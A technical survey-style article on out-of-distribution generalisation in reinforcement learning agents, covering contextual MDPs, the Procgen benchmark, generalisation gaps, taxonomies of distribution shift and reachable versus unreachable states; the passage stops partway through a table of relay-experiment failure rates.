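# Out-of-distribution generalisation for reinforcement learning agents

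## Agents, environments and training distributions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In research, the agent is usually a neural network and its environment is usually a simulator, such as a video game or a model of a robot arm. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is a trained agent's ability to act well in environments that come from a different source than its training environments. It matters to anyone who wants to train an agent in simulation and use it in the real world, where roads, patients and kitchens vary more than they do in any simulator.

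### Observation, action and reward

An agent and its environment interact in a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the current frame of a game, and chooses an action, such as a push of the joystick. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward and the next observation. An episode is the sequence of steps from a starting state to a natural end, such as a finished level or the loss of the player's last life.

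The standard model of the loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five parts:

- S, the set of states the environment can be in;
- A, the set of actions open to the agent;
- T(s′ | s, a), the transition function, which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
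- R(s, a, s′), the reward for that step;
- p(s₀), the probability distribution over starting states.

"Markov" refers to an assumption about T: the next state depends on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier.

Often the agent cannot see the whole state. In RandomMazes, a game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018), mazes are up to 25 cells wide, but the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) covers such cases by adding a set of possible observations and a function that turns each state into the observation the agent receives.

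A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it has observed. Researchers write it π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. In a POMDP a single observation may be too little to go on, so the policy can take the whole history of observations, actions and rewards as its input. The return is the total reward that a policy collects in an episode. Many algorithms discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

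return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

### When memorising passes for skill

This definition does not require a second environment, and for years researchers tested agents in the same environment they had trained them in. The best-known test bed was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of dozens of Atari 2600 games. Almost all of the games began in the same state every time and always produced the same result from the same sequence of actions.

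In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) measured how well an agent could play deterministic Atari games by memorisation alone. Their algorithm, the Brute, records every sequence of moves it has tried and mostly replays the best one so far. On Asterix it scored 6,909, against 3,501 for DQN, the neural-network agent that had made the Atari games famous as a benchmark. The researchers then made the game repeat the agent's previous action, instead of carrying out the new one, with probability 0.25 at each step. The Brute's score fell to 308, while DQN still scored 3,123. Even without this randomness, the Brute played some games poorly, scoring 1.1 on Freeway against DQN's 32.2. However, an earlier comparison under a different protocol had put it ahead of the best learning method of the day on 45 of 55 games.

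Random repeats catch an agent that replays a fixed list of moves, but they don't change the game itself, so they cannot show whether the agent could play a level it had never met. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* by training agents on levels that always came in the same order, much as in an Atari game. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers put the levels in random order at test time, the scores collapsed, which showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

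Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, traced overfitting to the simulators. A simulator is a finite, deterministic program whose only noise comes from a random seed, the number that starts its random-number generator. If the seed never changes, an agent with enough data will encounter all of that noise, and memorisation is inevitable.

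### Families of environments

Testing whether an agent has done more than memorise its environment requires many environments and a description of how they are related. Researchers usually describe them as a contextual MDP, which is a family of MDPs indexed by a context. The context specifies one environment in the family, and can be a seed, a level number or a setting such as the friction of a surface. The simulator draws a context c from a probability distribution p(c) at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The context may affect the starting state, the transitions, the rewards and the agent's observations, but all the MDPs in the family share the same set of actions.

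Kirk and colleagues point out that medical treatment fits the model. Each patient is a context, because patients react differently to the same drug and give different measurements. Treating a new patient therefore means acting in a new context, only part of which is visible in the medical history.

In the formal version, Kirk and colleagues fold the context into the state. The full state becomes the pair (s, c), and the transition function gives probability zero to any step that changes c. A contextual MDP with a hidden context is therefore a POMDP, even if the agent sees everything else, because it must act without being told which environment it is in. The quantity to maximise is an average over the family:

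expected return of π = average, over contexts c drawn from p(c), of the return of π in environment c

Most work on the subject still uses this model, according to *Before We Adapt* (2026).

The training distribution is the distribution from which the training contexts come. In practice, a researcher draws a finite sample of contexts and trains the agent only on those. A test environment outside the sample is within-distribution if it comes from the same distribution and out-of-distribution if it comes from any other source. Out-of-distribution environments can differ from the training ones in several ways. Generalising within the training distribution is not easy either. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when the sample is small, the policy that scores best on it typically does much worse on the distribution as a whole.

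### Procgen and the 200-level protocol

Procgen, a benchmark that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues released in 2019, puts these definitions into practice. It consists of 16 simple video games with levels generated by a program. The agent always receives a 64×64-pixel colour image and chooses from the same 15 actions. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze of between 3×3 and 25×25 cells. In Heist, the player collects coloured keys to open the locks around a gem. In Miner, a robot digs for diamonds under falling boulders, and StarPilot is a side-scrolling shooter.

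Each game is one contextual MDP whose context is the seed. The seed completely determines the level, including its layout, artwork and enemy placement. The agent sees the resulting images but not the seed.

In the standard protocol, researchers train an agent on 200 fixed levels of each game's easy setting for 25 million steps, then test it on the full distribution of levels. (The hard setting uses 500 levels and, by default, 200 million steps.) Some researchers exclude the training levels from the test set. For example, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on levels 0 to 199 and tests from level 200 onward. This precaution changes little because there are so many possible seeds. Either way, the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so the protocol measures generalisation within the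 training distribution. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026), a study of learning across parallel environments, still follows the older custom of reporting returns on the 200 training levels.

Two hundred levels are few enough for an agent to overfit, learning features of those levels that are useless elsewhere. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from Ninja, a platform game with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Two levels open with the same arrangement of ledges and bombs, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. The correct action in both is to move right. A standard agent needs 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one, so with the paper's discount of γ = 0.999, the reward is worth about 9.8 at the start of the black level and 9.5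 at the start of the blue one.

Many algorithms train one network both to choose actions and to predict the return. Suppose two training levels have similar opening positions, but the one with a black background has a higher return. The network can predict both returns correctly only by using a feature specific to each level, such as the background. It learns to associate black with a higher return, which holds only for these two levels. Because the same internal features feed the choice of action, the policy may act wrongly on a new level with a different background.

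### Zero-shot tests and the generalisation gap

A test is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training in the test environment. An earlier benchmark, based on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, instead allowed a million steps of extra training on the test levels. The zero-shot condition rules out updates to the network's parameters but allows memory, so a policy that takes its history as input may still adjust to its surroundings within a single episode.

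The generalisation gap compares the two sets of environments:

gap = average return in training environments − average return in test environments

A large gap between training and test performance is a sign of overfitting. A policy that has learned nothing will have a gap of about zero, because it does equally badly everywhere, so a gap of zero does not by itself show perfect generalisation. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured this by running a policy that picks actions uniformly at random on the same Procgen levels as trained agents. The trained agents used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the most common algorithm on this benchmark, with 200 training levels and 100 test levels.

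| Game | Policy | Training levels | Test levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | random | 1.40 | 1.67 | −0.27 |
| StarPilot | PPO, 8 million steps | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 |
| Miner | random | 1.24 | 1.17 | 0.07 |
| Miner | PPO, 8 million steps | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 |
| Heist | random | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
| Heist | PPO, 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |

In StarPilot, the random and trained policies have almost the same gap, although the trained policy scores eleven times as much on new levels. In Miner, the random policy has a much smaller gap but performs much worse. In Heist, the trained agent's return on its 200 training levels was nearly double that of random play, but on new levels it stole the gem about as often as random play did, roughly three times in ten. Its gap of 3.94 therefore reflects skill that is limited to the training levels.

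A gap can also shrink because training went worse. On Maze, Raileanu and Fergus recorded 9.1 in training and 5.5 in testing for PPO, and 6.4 and 5.6 for IDAAC, their own algorithm, which separates the choice of actions from the prediction of return. The gap fell from 3.6 to 0.8 while the test return hardly moved. Nor was that test return much to begin with. When Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained a policy that could not see the screen at all, it scored about 5 on easy Maze. (IDAAC did far better on other games, such as BigFish, where it raised the test return from 3.7 to 18.5.)

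Reporting the gap between training and test returns can still be useful. Benchmark games differ greatly from the fields where agents will eventually be used, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that someone applying an algorithm to a new setting might prefer a lower but more predictable return. They still recommend the test return as the main measure, with the gap reported beside it. The Maze results support this recommendation, since the more predictable agent performed poorly in both training and testing.

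Both measures depend on how the tester selects actions, which researchers often leave unstated. A policy assigns probabilities to actions, and the tester can either sample from these or always take the most probable action. Keshari found that the same trained Miner agents scored 5.93 on new levels when actions were sampled and 0.60, worse than random play, when the most probable action was always taken. Of eleven published Procgen codebases that test on new levels, nine did not explicitly choose between the two methods when testing.

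### From games to deployment

Failure to generalise does no harm in a video game, but it could be dangerous elsewhere. The Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group (OATML) trained agents to reach a goal in small grid mazes without stepping into lava. Agents that performed perfectly on their training mazes still walked into the lava in some new mazes from the same distribution. When a robot moves from a simulator to a real building, there is no guarantee that the building will resemble its training environments.

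This raises three questions. The first is what "outside the training distribution" means for an agent. Unlike an image classifier, an agent helps determine what it will observe through its choices, so it can end up in unfamiliar situations without anyone changing the environment. The second is when good behaviour outside the distribution is possible. Kirk and colleagues remark that it is easy to design contextual MDPs in which generalising to new contexts is impossible without strong prior knowledge of those contexts. If so, better algorithms alone will not close every generalisation gap. The third is whether to study first how performance on unseen environments from the training distribution improves with more computation, larger models and more training environments, or to go straight to environments outside that distribution.

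## Defining the shift by how the environments differ

One way to define out-of-distribution testing is to compare the environments an agent trains in with the environments it faces afterwards. In a contextual MDP, that means comparing contexts. Kirk and colleagues begin with one large family of environments, which has a context set C and a probability distribution p(c) over it. The researcher picks a training set and a test set of contexts, both of them subsets of C. Restricting the family to a subset C′ gives a smaller family with its own distribution:

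p′(c) = p(c) / Z if c is in C′, and 0 otherwise

Z is the total probability of the contexts in C′, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The agent trains in the family restricted to the training set, and its score is its expected return in the family restricted to the test set.

### Unseen, more frequent or new

The formula, read literally, makes every new Procgen level out-of-distribution, since any seed outside the 200 training seeds has zero probability during training. Kirk and colleagues nevertheless treat such a level as unseen but within-distribution, because its seed comes from the same range as the training seeds. A robot that trains in a simulator and then works in a real kitchen faces a different kind of shift, because more sampling from the simulator would never have produced that kitchen.

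A test distribution can also differ from the training distribution without containing anything new. Suppose a driving agent trains on dry roads in 90% of its episodes and on icy roads in the other 10%, and then works in a town where half the roads are icy. The formula above cannot produce this case, because restricting a family to a subset leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining contexts unchanged. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses a looser definition, with separate distributions over contexts for training and evaluation, which also covers changes in frequency. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, counts any statistical difference as out-of-distribution. Under that definition, a translation system trained on United Nations documents is operating out of distribution if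 its users merely favour different words.

Using one name for both cases hides a practical difference. When only the frequencies of the environments change, anyone who knows the new frequencies can calculate the agent's new average return from its training results. Suppose the best possible return on any road is 10, and the driving agent earns 10 on dry roads and 2 on icy ones. If 10% of roads are icy in training and 50% are icy in the town, its average return falls from 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, although it handles each kind of road as well as before.

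If no context is more than w times as probable in the test as in training, the average shortfall from the best possible return can grow by at most a factor of w. Here ice becomes five times as common, and the shortfall grows from 0.8 to 4. If the town also has gravel roads, which had zero probability in training, w is infinite and the training results set no limit on the shortfall.

How often each level appears in training also affects what the agent learns. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* examines agents that practise some training levels more often than others, and considers two ways they fail, overfitting and over-generalisation. *DRED* (2024) describes agents trained on levels that an algorithm designed. Their scores on those levels showed that they were learning, but to solve a different family of environments from the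 intended one.

### Which part of the environment changes

Kirk and colleagues sort environments by which parts of the Markov decision process (MDP) vary with the context: the initial states, the observations, the dynamics or the reward function. A self-driving car would face all four kinds of variation.

| What varies | Part of the MDP | Example for a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | p(s₀) | a different city |
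| Dynamics | T(s′ \| s, a) | a different road surface |
| Observation | the function from states to observations | different weather or light |
| Reward | R(s, a, s′) | a different destination |

When the reward varies between environments, the agent usually needs some indication of the goal. If a self-driving car is not given its passenger's destination, no single policy will work for every passenger.

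Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting state and 29 vary the observations, but only 20 vary the reward and 19 vary the dynamics. Much of this imbalance exists because it is easier to rearrange or repaint a scene than to build a simulator with adjustable physics. As a result, these benchmarks provide more evidence about generalisation to new layouts and appearances than to new physics.

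Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, add a fifth place where a shift can enter, the implementation of the policy. An engineer might store a trained network's parameters at lower numerical precision, for example, and so alter the probabilities of its actions. Their starting point is the joint probability of everything that happens in one step, where o is the observation and r the reward:

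p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Each factor on the right corresponds to one mechanism, and a shift is a change in at least one of them. At the start of an episode, p(s) is the distribution over starting states; later states come from the dynamics. Wibowo and colleagues do not count it as a shift when the agent visits different states only because learning has changed its policy.

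Under this definition, a shift can occur without changing the distribution of the agent's first observations. In one of their examples, an agent begins 70% of its episodes on the left of a room and 30% on the right, and its camera shows the correct side. The shift swaps these two frequencies and mirrors the camera image. The agent still sees "left" at the start of 70% of episodes, even though both the starting state and the observation mechanism have changed. It can notice the shift only when it moves.

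Researchers classify similar environmental changes differently. Kirk and colleagues classify weather and lighting as variation in the observation. Wibowo and colleagues classify fixed weather in a driving simulator as part of the starting state, lights that move during an episode as part of the dynamics, and only changes to the camera as observation shifts. Both classifications are valid because a modeller can choose whether the state includes the weather. The description "robust to observation shift" is therefore incomplete without an account of what the researchers changed.

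An agent's performance depends heavily on which part of the environment changes. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results on simulated robot-hand tasks. PIE-G, an algorithm that learns from images, succeeded about 86% of the time in training, 60% under the harder colour changes and only 16% under the harder changes of camera view. Another algorithm, SGQN, was more sensitive to colour. Its success rate fell from about 89% in training to 32% with new colours and 51% with new camera views.

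### Interpolation and extrapolation

Many contexts consist of numbers that a researcher can set, such as the length of a pendulum. Test values can then lie inside or outside the training range. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) gives the usual definitions. A test measures interpolation if all its context values fall within the limits of the training values, and extrapolation if they all fall outside. A test with several factors can do both, for example by interpolating in mass and extrapolating in length.

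The range of each factor fully describes the training set only if training covers every combination of values. In a counterexample from Kirk and colleagues, friction takes a value between 0.5 and 1 in some training episodes while gravity stays at 1. In the others, gravity takes a value between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Plotted with friction on one axis and gravity on the other, the training contexts form two sides of a square that meet at (1, 1). The agent never trains with both friction and gravity below 1.

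Kirk and colleagues call a test on such new pairings combinatorial interpolation, but they describe it in two ways that disagree. One description covers contexts whose values the agent has seen separately but never in combination. That is the whole square apart from the two training sides. The other description covers contexts within the convex hull of the training set, the smallest region that contains the training set along with every straight line between two of its points. In this example the hull is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1). Its sloping side runs between (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5), so a point in the square belongs to the hull only if

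friction + gravity ≥ 1.5

The triangle fills half of the square, and for the other half the two descriptions give different answers.

| Friction, gravity | Both values seen in training? | Sum | Inside the convex hull? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | yes, separately | 1.8 | yes |
| 0.5, 0.9 | yes, separately | 1.4 | no |
| 0.5, 0.5 | yes, separately | 1.0 | no |
| 0.2, 0.5 | no, friction is too low | 0.7 | no |

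The survey's own examples of combinatorial interpolation are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), and both lie outside the hull.

This mistake in wording matters because the two halves of the square can differ in difficulty. A point in the hull is a weighted average of training contexts. For instance, (0.9, 0.9) is 60% of (1, 1), 20% of (0.5, 1) and 20% of (1, 0.5), but no weighted average of training contexts gives (0.5, 0.5).

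Elementary physics supports this. On level ground, the maximum force keeping a walking robot's foot from slipping is proportional to friction times gravity. During training this product ranges from 0.5 to 1. At (0.9, 0.9) it is 0.81, which is within that range, but at (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.25, half the lowest value in training.

Still, the definition based on separately seen values is the better general one, because it also works for factors with no natural order, such as colour schemes or game modes, where the hull is just the list of values seen in training. However, it doesn't guarantee that the test is easy.

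Kirk and colleagues also rank the tests by expected difficulty. They expect interpolation along an ordered factor to be the easiest, followed by new combinations that involve an unordered factor, and then extrapolation along an ordered factor, such as stacking more blocks than in training. They expect extrapolation along an unordered factor, such as a new game mode, to be the hardest. Difficulty also rises with the number of factors that require extrapolation and falls as training covers a wider range of values. In the friction and gravity example, varying both factors at the same time during training would make the test contexts easier, because the agent could learn that they vary independently.

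### Why seeds are not enough

A researcher who controls only a seed cannot choose to run any of these tests, because the order of the seeds is unrelated to the features of the levels. Seeds 41 and 42 need not produce similar levels, and larger seeds do not produce darker caves or longer mazes. Testing on seeds outside the training range therefore does not ensure that the levels' features fall outside the range seen in training.

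Kirk and colleagues conclude that the only meaningful choice in such benchmarks is the number of training levels. A researcher can train on a single level, on a small set, as in Procgen, or on every level except a few held back for testing. They consider the last option a weak test that detects little besides memorisation, but still better than the old practice of testing agents in their training environment.

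Seeds also make failures hard to explain. If an agent does badly on a new level of Heist, the researcher cannot tell from the score whether the maze, the arrangement of locks or the artwork caused the trouble, because all three changed at once. The researcher also cannot easily confirm that a test level contains a combination missing from the training levels. Finding out would require labelling the generated levels or modifying the generator to expose how it sets each factor.

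For these reasons, Kirk and colleagues want benchmarks with controllable factors. They recommend combining these factors with random generation, which is often the only practical source of enough variety. Of the 55 environments in their catalogue, 21 use random generation. Obstacle Tower, a 3D game, generates its floor layouts at random but lets the researcher control their appearance. MiniHack lets the researcher specify an entire environment in a description language and leave any part of it to random generation.

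Physical simulators can offer even more direct control. Ndir and colleagues used the CARL library to vary a pendulum's length, a car's engine power and a four-legged robot's torso mass. With settings like these, a researcher can say exactly which values lie outside the training range.

### Measuring the size of a shift

Naming the factors shows how two environments differ, but not how far apart they are. A context is only a label, and the definition of a contextual MDP includes no distance between labels. Some theoretical work assumes a distance. In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025), for example, contexts lie in a convex subset of a Banach space, a kind of vector space in which every vector has a length. This suits quantities such as mass and friction, but researchers still have to choose the scale.

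The choice of scale can even decide whether a test lies inside the convex hull. In the friction and gravity example, an environment with friction 0.7 and gravity 0.75 has a sum of 1.45, just outside. If the researcher measures both factors on a logarithmic scale, the sloping side of the hull becomes the curve friction × gravity = 0.5. The product is 0.525, so the same environment is now inside. (Whether a single value falls within its training limits does not depend on the scale.)

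The type of shift also depends on which factors are used to describe the environments. The point (0.5, 0.5) is extrapolation if each environment is described by its grip, meaning friction times gravity, but combinatorial interpolation if friction and gravity are listed separately.

Shifts of the same numerical size can also differ greatly in strength. Wibowo and colleagues cite an experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, in which a PPO agent trained without noise had a return of 5,751. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to the observations cut its return to 901, while adding the same noise to the actions cut it only to 3,790. They warn that equal standard deviations may not mean equally strong shifts, so the experiment does not prove that observation shifts are worse in general.

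Similar contexts may also require opposite behaviour. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, built environments in which a hidden factor reverses the effect of every motor command or swaps two control channels. Two robots may have almost identical leg lengths, but if one has reversed motors, a policy halfway between the two correct ones would be useless for both. Their benchmark also includes factors that vary smoothly, but the required direction of action changes between regions of the context space.

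Researchers have proposed many distances between MDPs. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) divides them into two groups. Measures in one group, called model-based, compare the environments themselves. One such measure, compliance, is the average probability that the old environment would have generated the transitions observed in the new one. Other model-based measures compare states by their rewards and transitions. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) extends this approach to arbitrary pairs of MDPs.

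Performance-based measures compare what agents learn in the two environments, or measure how much training in the old environment helps in the new one. A distance should arguably predict this help, but measuring it usually requires running the transfer experiment first. Model-based measures can be computed before the experiment, but Visús and colleagues know of no theoretical guarantee that the closest environment is close enough for the old training to help. They doubt that any single measure will suit every problem.

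A distance designed for one family of environments can still be useful. *DRED* compares sets of small grid levels by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It also tracks the shortest path from start to goal and the densities of lava and moss tiles. These features suit grid mazes with lava but don't apply to other environments, such as a pendulum.

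In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) tried to supply a more general scale because, they objected, existing benchmarks have no clearly defined measure of how the distance between contexts affects performance. They wrote their own versions of the Atari games PacMan, Pong and Breakout, small enough for a program to list every state and calculate every transition probability. They then added normally distributed noise to these probabilities, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the mild version and 0.5 in the strong one, and rescaled them to sum to 1. A move to the right could then occasionally lead to a state that the original game would never have reached. More noise meant a greater distance from the original game.

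To test how the distance between training and test environments affects performance, the researchers trained one agent in the original game and another in a noisy version, then tested both in the noisy version. In many of the 60 game variations, the agent trained without noise scored higher, even though the other agent had trained in the test environment itself. Distance alone therefore doesn't determine how much performance is lost. The researchers compare this result to learning tennis indoors, away from the wind. The agent trained in the noisy version tended to score higher when the two agents had explored different combinations of states and actions during training.

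The result weakens the case for using noise as a general measure of distance between environments. The standard deviation measures how much the researchers disturbed the transition probabilities, and both agents did worse under stronger noise. But stronger noise also makes the game harder, even for an agent trained in it, so a lower score may reflect difficulty rather than distance. The scale also covers only one kind of change. Bono and colleagues separately tested meaningful changes to the rules, such as ghosts that teleport in PacMan, and the noise scale does not measure how far a teleporting ghost is from an ordinary one. Their main results also come from simple algorithms that store a value for each state and action in a table, so it is unclear whether the findings extend to deep reinforcement learning.

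## Defining the shift by what the agent experiences

Comparing environments ignores the agent's influence on what it sees. Whoever collects a classifier's images determines their distribution, but the states an agent experiences depend partly on its policy. Two agents in the same environment can therefore experience very different states, and the states a single agent experiences change as it learns.

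For this reason, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the usual held-out test set is a poor fit for reinforcement learning. Withholding some of the recorded steps from training and testing the agent on them would only measure how well the agent uses data it has already collected, so an agent that had explored only a small part of its environment could pass.

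Small risks also add up. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the states it knows. The chance that it has left them at least once within 100 steps is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A classifier that meets an unfamiliar image 1% of the time will probably see a familiar one next, but an agent that enters an unfamiliar state may be unable to return to familiar ones. If an agent has a 1% chance of leaving familiar states at each step and never returns, it will spend on average about 37% of a 100-step episode in unfamiliar states.

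### Habits tied to a route

An agent's policy can create the misleading patterns that the agent later relies on. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding and demonstrate it in a maze with two goals at the far end. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates the correct goal. The reward is +1 for reaching that goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The agent never sees the signal again but can remember it.

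In the maze, a trained agent goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then follows the shortest path. From then on its position reveals which signal it received, so it can forget the signal and still choose the correct goal. When PPO agents trained in this maze were tested with a patch of ice in the middle, they slipped from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. Their returns dropped because agents that had slipped could no longer pick the right goal.

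Suau and colleagues call the problem out-of-trajectory generalisation, because the ice forces the agent onto routes it could have followed in the original maze. Under a definition based on environments, the ice would instead count as a change in dynamics.

In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) gives the example of a corridor with seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, with a key at the left end and a door at the right. During training, the agent always starts in cell 2, fetches the key and walks to the door. It always has the key by the time it reaches cell 3, so from there on it can ignore whether it is carrying the key. An agent that learns to ignore this will try to open the door even if it starts in cell 6 without the key.

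The training algorithm affects how strongly such habits form. In three simple environments, Suau found that agents trained on the raw value of each action failed when they were off their usual routes. Agents trained on the advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, coped well. But PPO also uses the advantage, and the agents that failed on the ice were trained with PPO. Suau reports that details such as batch size can significantly change what an agent learns to ignore.

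### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues sort states by how a trained agent could come to be in them:

- On-policy states are those the agent encounters, with more than some small probability, when it follows its own policy from a permitted starting state.
- Off-policy states are those that some other policy would encounter but the agent's own does not.
- Unreachable states are valid states of the environment that no policy would encounter from a permitted starting state.

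In one gridworld, the agent starts at a fixed point on the left and every move takes it one column to the right, so it can never reach the upper left corner, although an agent placed there could still get to the goal. The term "valid" excludes nonsense such as a screen of random pixels, on which nobody would expect an agent to play well.

The researchers use "interpolation" for good performance in off-policy states and "extrapolation" for good performance in unreachable states. Both terms mean something different when they are defined by ranges of context values. The researchers consider unreachable states the real test of generalisation because an agent that stores a separate value for every state and action could, with enough exploration, act perfectly in every reachable state without generalising.

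They tested a DQN agent on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in the lines of a grid while avoiding five enemies. They produced off-policy states by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions in mid-game, or by having it take over games begun by other agents or people. They produced unreachable states by making small changes to the opening position, which their own version of the game let them edit.

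*Building an Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Lee, 2020) gives the full figures. Each number below is a return divided by the standard agent's return in the normal game. The second agent began every training episode with 50 random actions. The last column gives the results for agents trained on the changed game.

| Test state | Standard agent | 50 random opening actions | Trained on the change |
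|---|---|---|---|
| *Off-policy* | | | |
| After 10 random actions | 1.00 | 1.13 | – |
| After 20 random actions | 0.94 | 1.12 | – |
| From another agent's game | 0.15 | 0.24 | – |
| From a person's game | 0.09 | 0.13 | – |
| *Unreachable* | | | |
| One line added | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| One to four enemies removed | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| One enemy moved along its path | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| One to four lines already filled | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
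| Random starting position | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

When a few lines were already filled, the agent started closer to finishing the level, yet its return fell by 90%. In this test and the one with a random starting position, it mostly stood still and often lost without filling a line. The last column shows that these two versions of the game are not much harder in themselves. That comparison does not work for the removed enemies, because the agent trained on that change did worse than the standard one.

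Testing with random actions, a common check of robustness, would have missed the problem, because the agent's performance barely dropped after 20 of them. Whether an agent could have reached a state is also a poor guide to how hard it will find that state. The agent did far worse in positions from people's games, which it could have reached, than with an added line, which it could never have encountered. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because a game in progress has fewer lines left to fill and the researchers trained no comparison agents for those states.

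### Reachable and unreachable generalisation

The same idea extends to families of environments. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state reachable if some sequence of actions has a non-zero probability of leading to it in the training contexts. In their setting, the agent can see everything that affects rewards and transitions, so a context amounts to a starting state, and a test context is reachable if its starting state is reachable.

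A policy that is optimal in every reachable state is also optimal in every reachable test context, because no action can take the agent out of the reachable set. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) admit in *Explore-Go* that "generalisation" may be the wrong word here, since a policy that had memorised every reachable state would perform perfectly. In unreachable contexts, the same policy could be arbitrarily bad.

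Their main test bed is Four Rooms, a small grid in which the agent walks through doorways to a goal. The agent can change its own position and direction, but not the doorways or the goal. A test context is therefore reachable only if its doorways and goal match those of a training context.

In the 2023 experiment, Weltevrede and colleagues trained DQN agents on 40 starting states and varied how long the agents kept taking random actions. More exploration hardly affected the training return, but the resulting policies were optimal in a larger share of the reachable states. Test returns rose in reachable contexts, as the argument predicts, and also in unreachable ones, which the argument does not cover.

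The 2024 paper explains the second improvement with a cross-shaped grid. Each of four training contexts has its own background colour and starts the agent on a different arm, and the goal is always in the centre. On the shortest routes, the agent can choose the correct move from the colour alone. An agent that also visits the other arms sees every colour paired with every move, so colour no longer predicts the correct move. A PPO agent solved all four training contexts but failed on a new colour. The researchers' method starts each training episode with a period of pure exploration, then trains from wherever the agent ends up. Agents trained this way handled the new colour.

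More exploration does not always improve generalisation. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 200 Four Rooms contexts and tested them on 200 unreachable ones. A rival method explored more of the possible states and actions than theirs, but it generalised worse and estimated future return less accurately.

A state can be unreachable and still be in-distribution in the sense based on contexts. The 200 test contexts were unreachable but came from the same distribution as the training contexts. A new Procgen level is normally unreachable too, since no move turns one level into another. The corridor with the key has a state that is reachable but out-of-distribution. No training episode starts in cell 6 without the key, but an agent could get there by walking right.

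### The relay experiment

A driver may hand control to a self-driving system at any moment, and the system must cope with whatever position and speed the car has. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) tested this by making agents continue from states that other agents had produced. Witty and colleagues had done the same in Amidar, but Lan, Zhang and Hsieh also checked that a competent agent could succeed from those states.

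They call a state controllable if it lies on a trajectory with a high return and enough time remains to continue. To find such states, they trained 160 agents to move four simulated robots, with ten agents for each of four algorithms on each robot. They kept the 100 trajectories with the highest returns out of 200 from each agent, and took five states from each trajectory. Another agent then took over from each state, and failed if the simulator ended the episode early, usually because the robot had fallen.

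The table gives failure rates for two of the algorithms, PPO and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). In the relay columns, both agents trained with the same algorithm and differed only in their random seeds.

| Robot | PPO, own states | PPO, relay | SAC, own states | SAC, relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker2d | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
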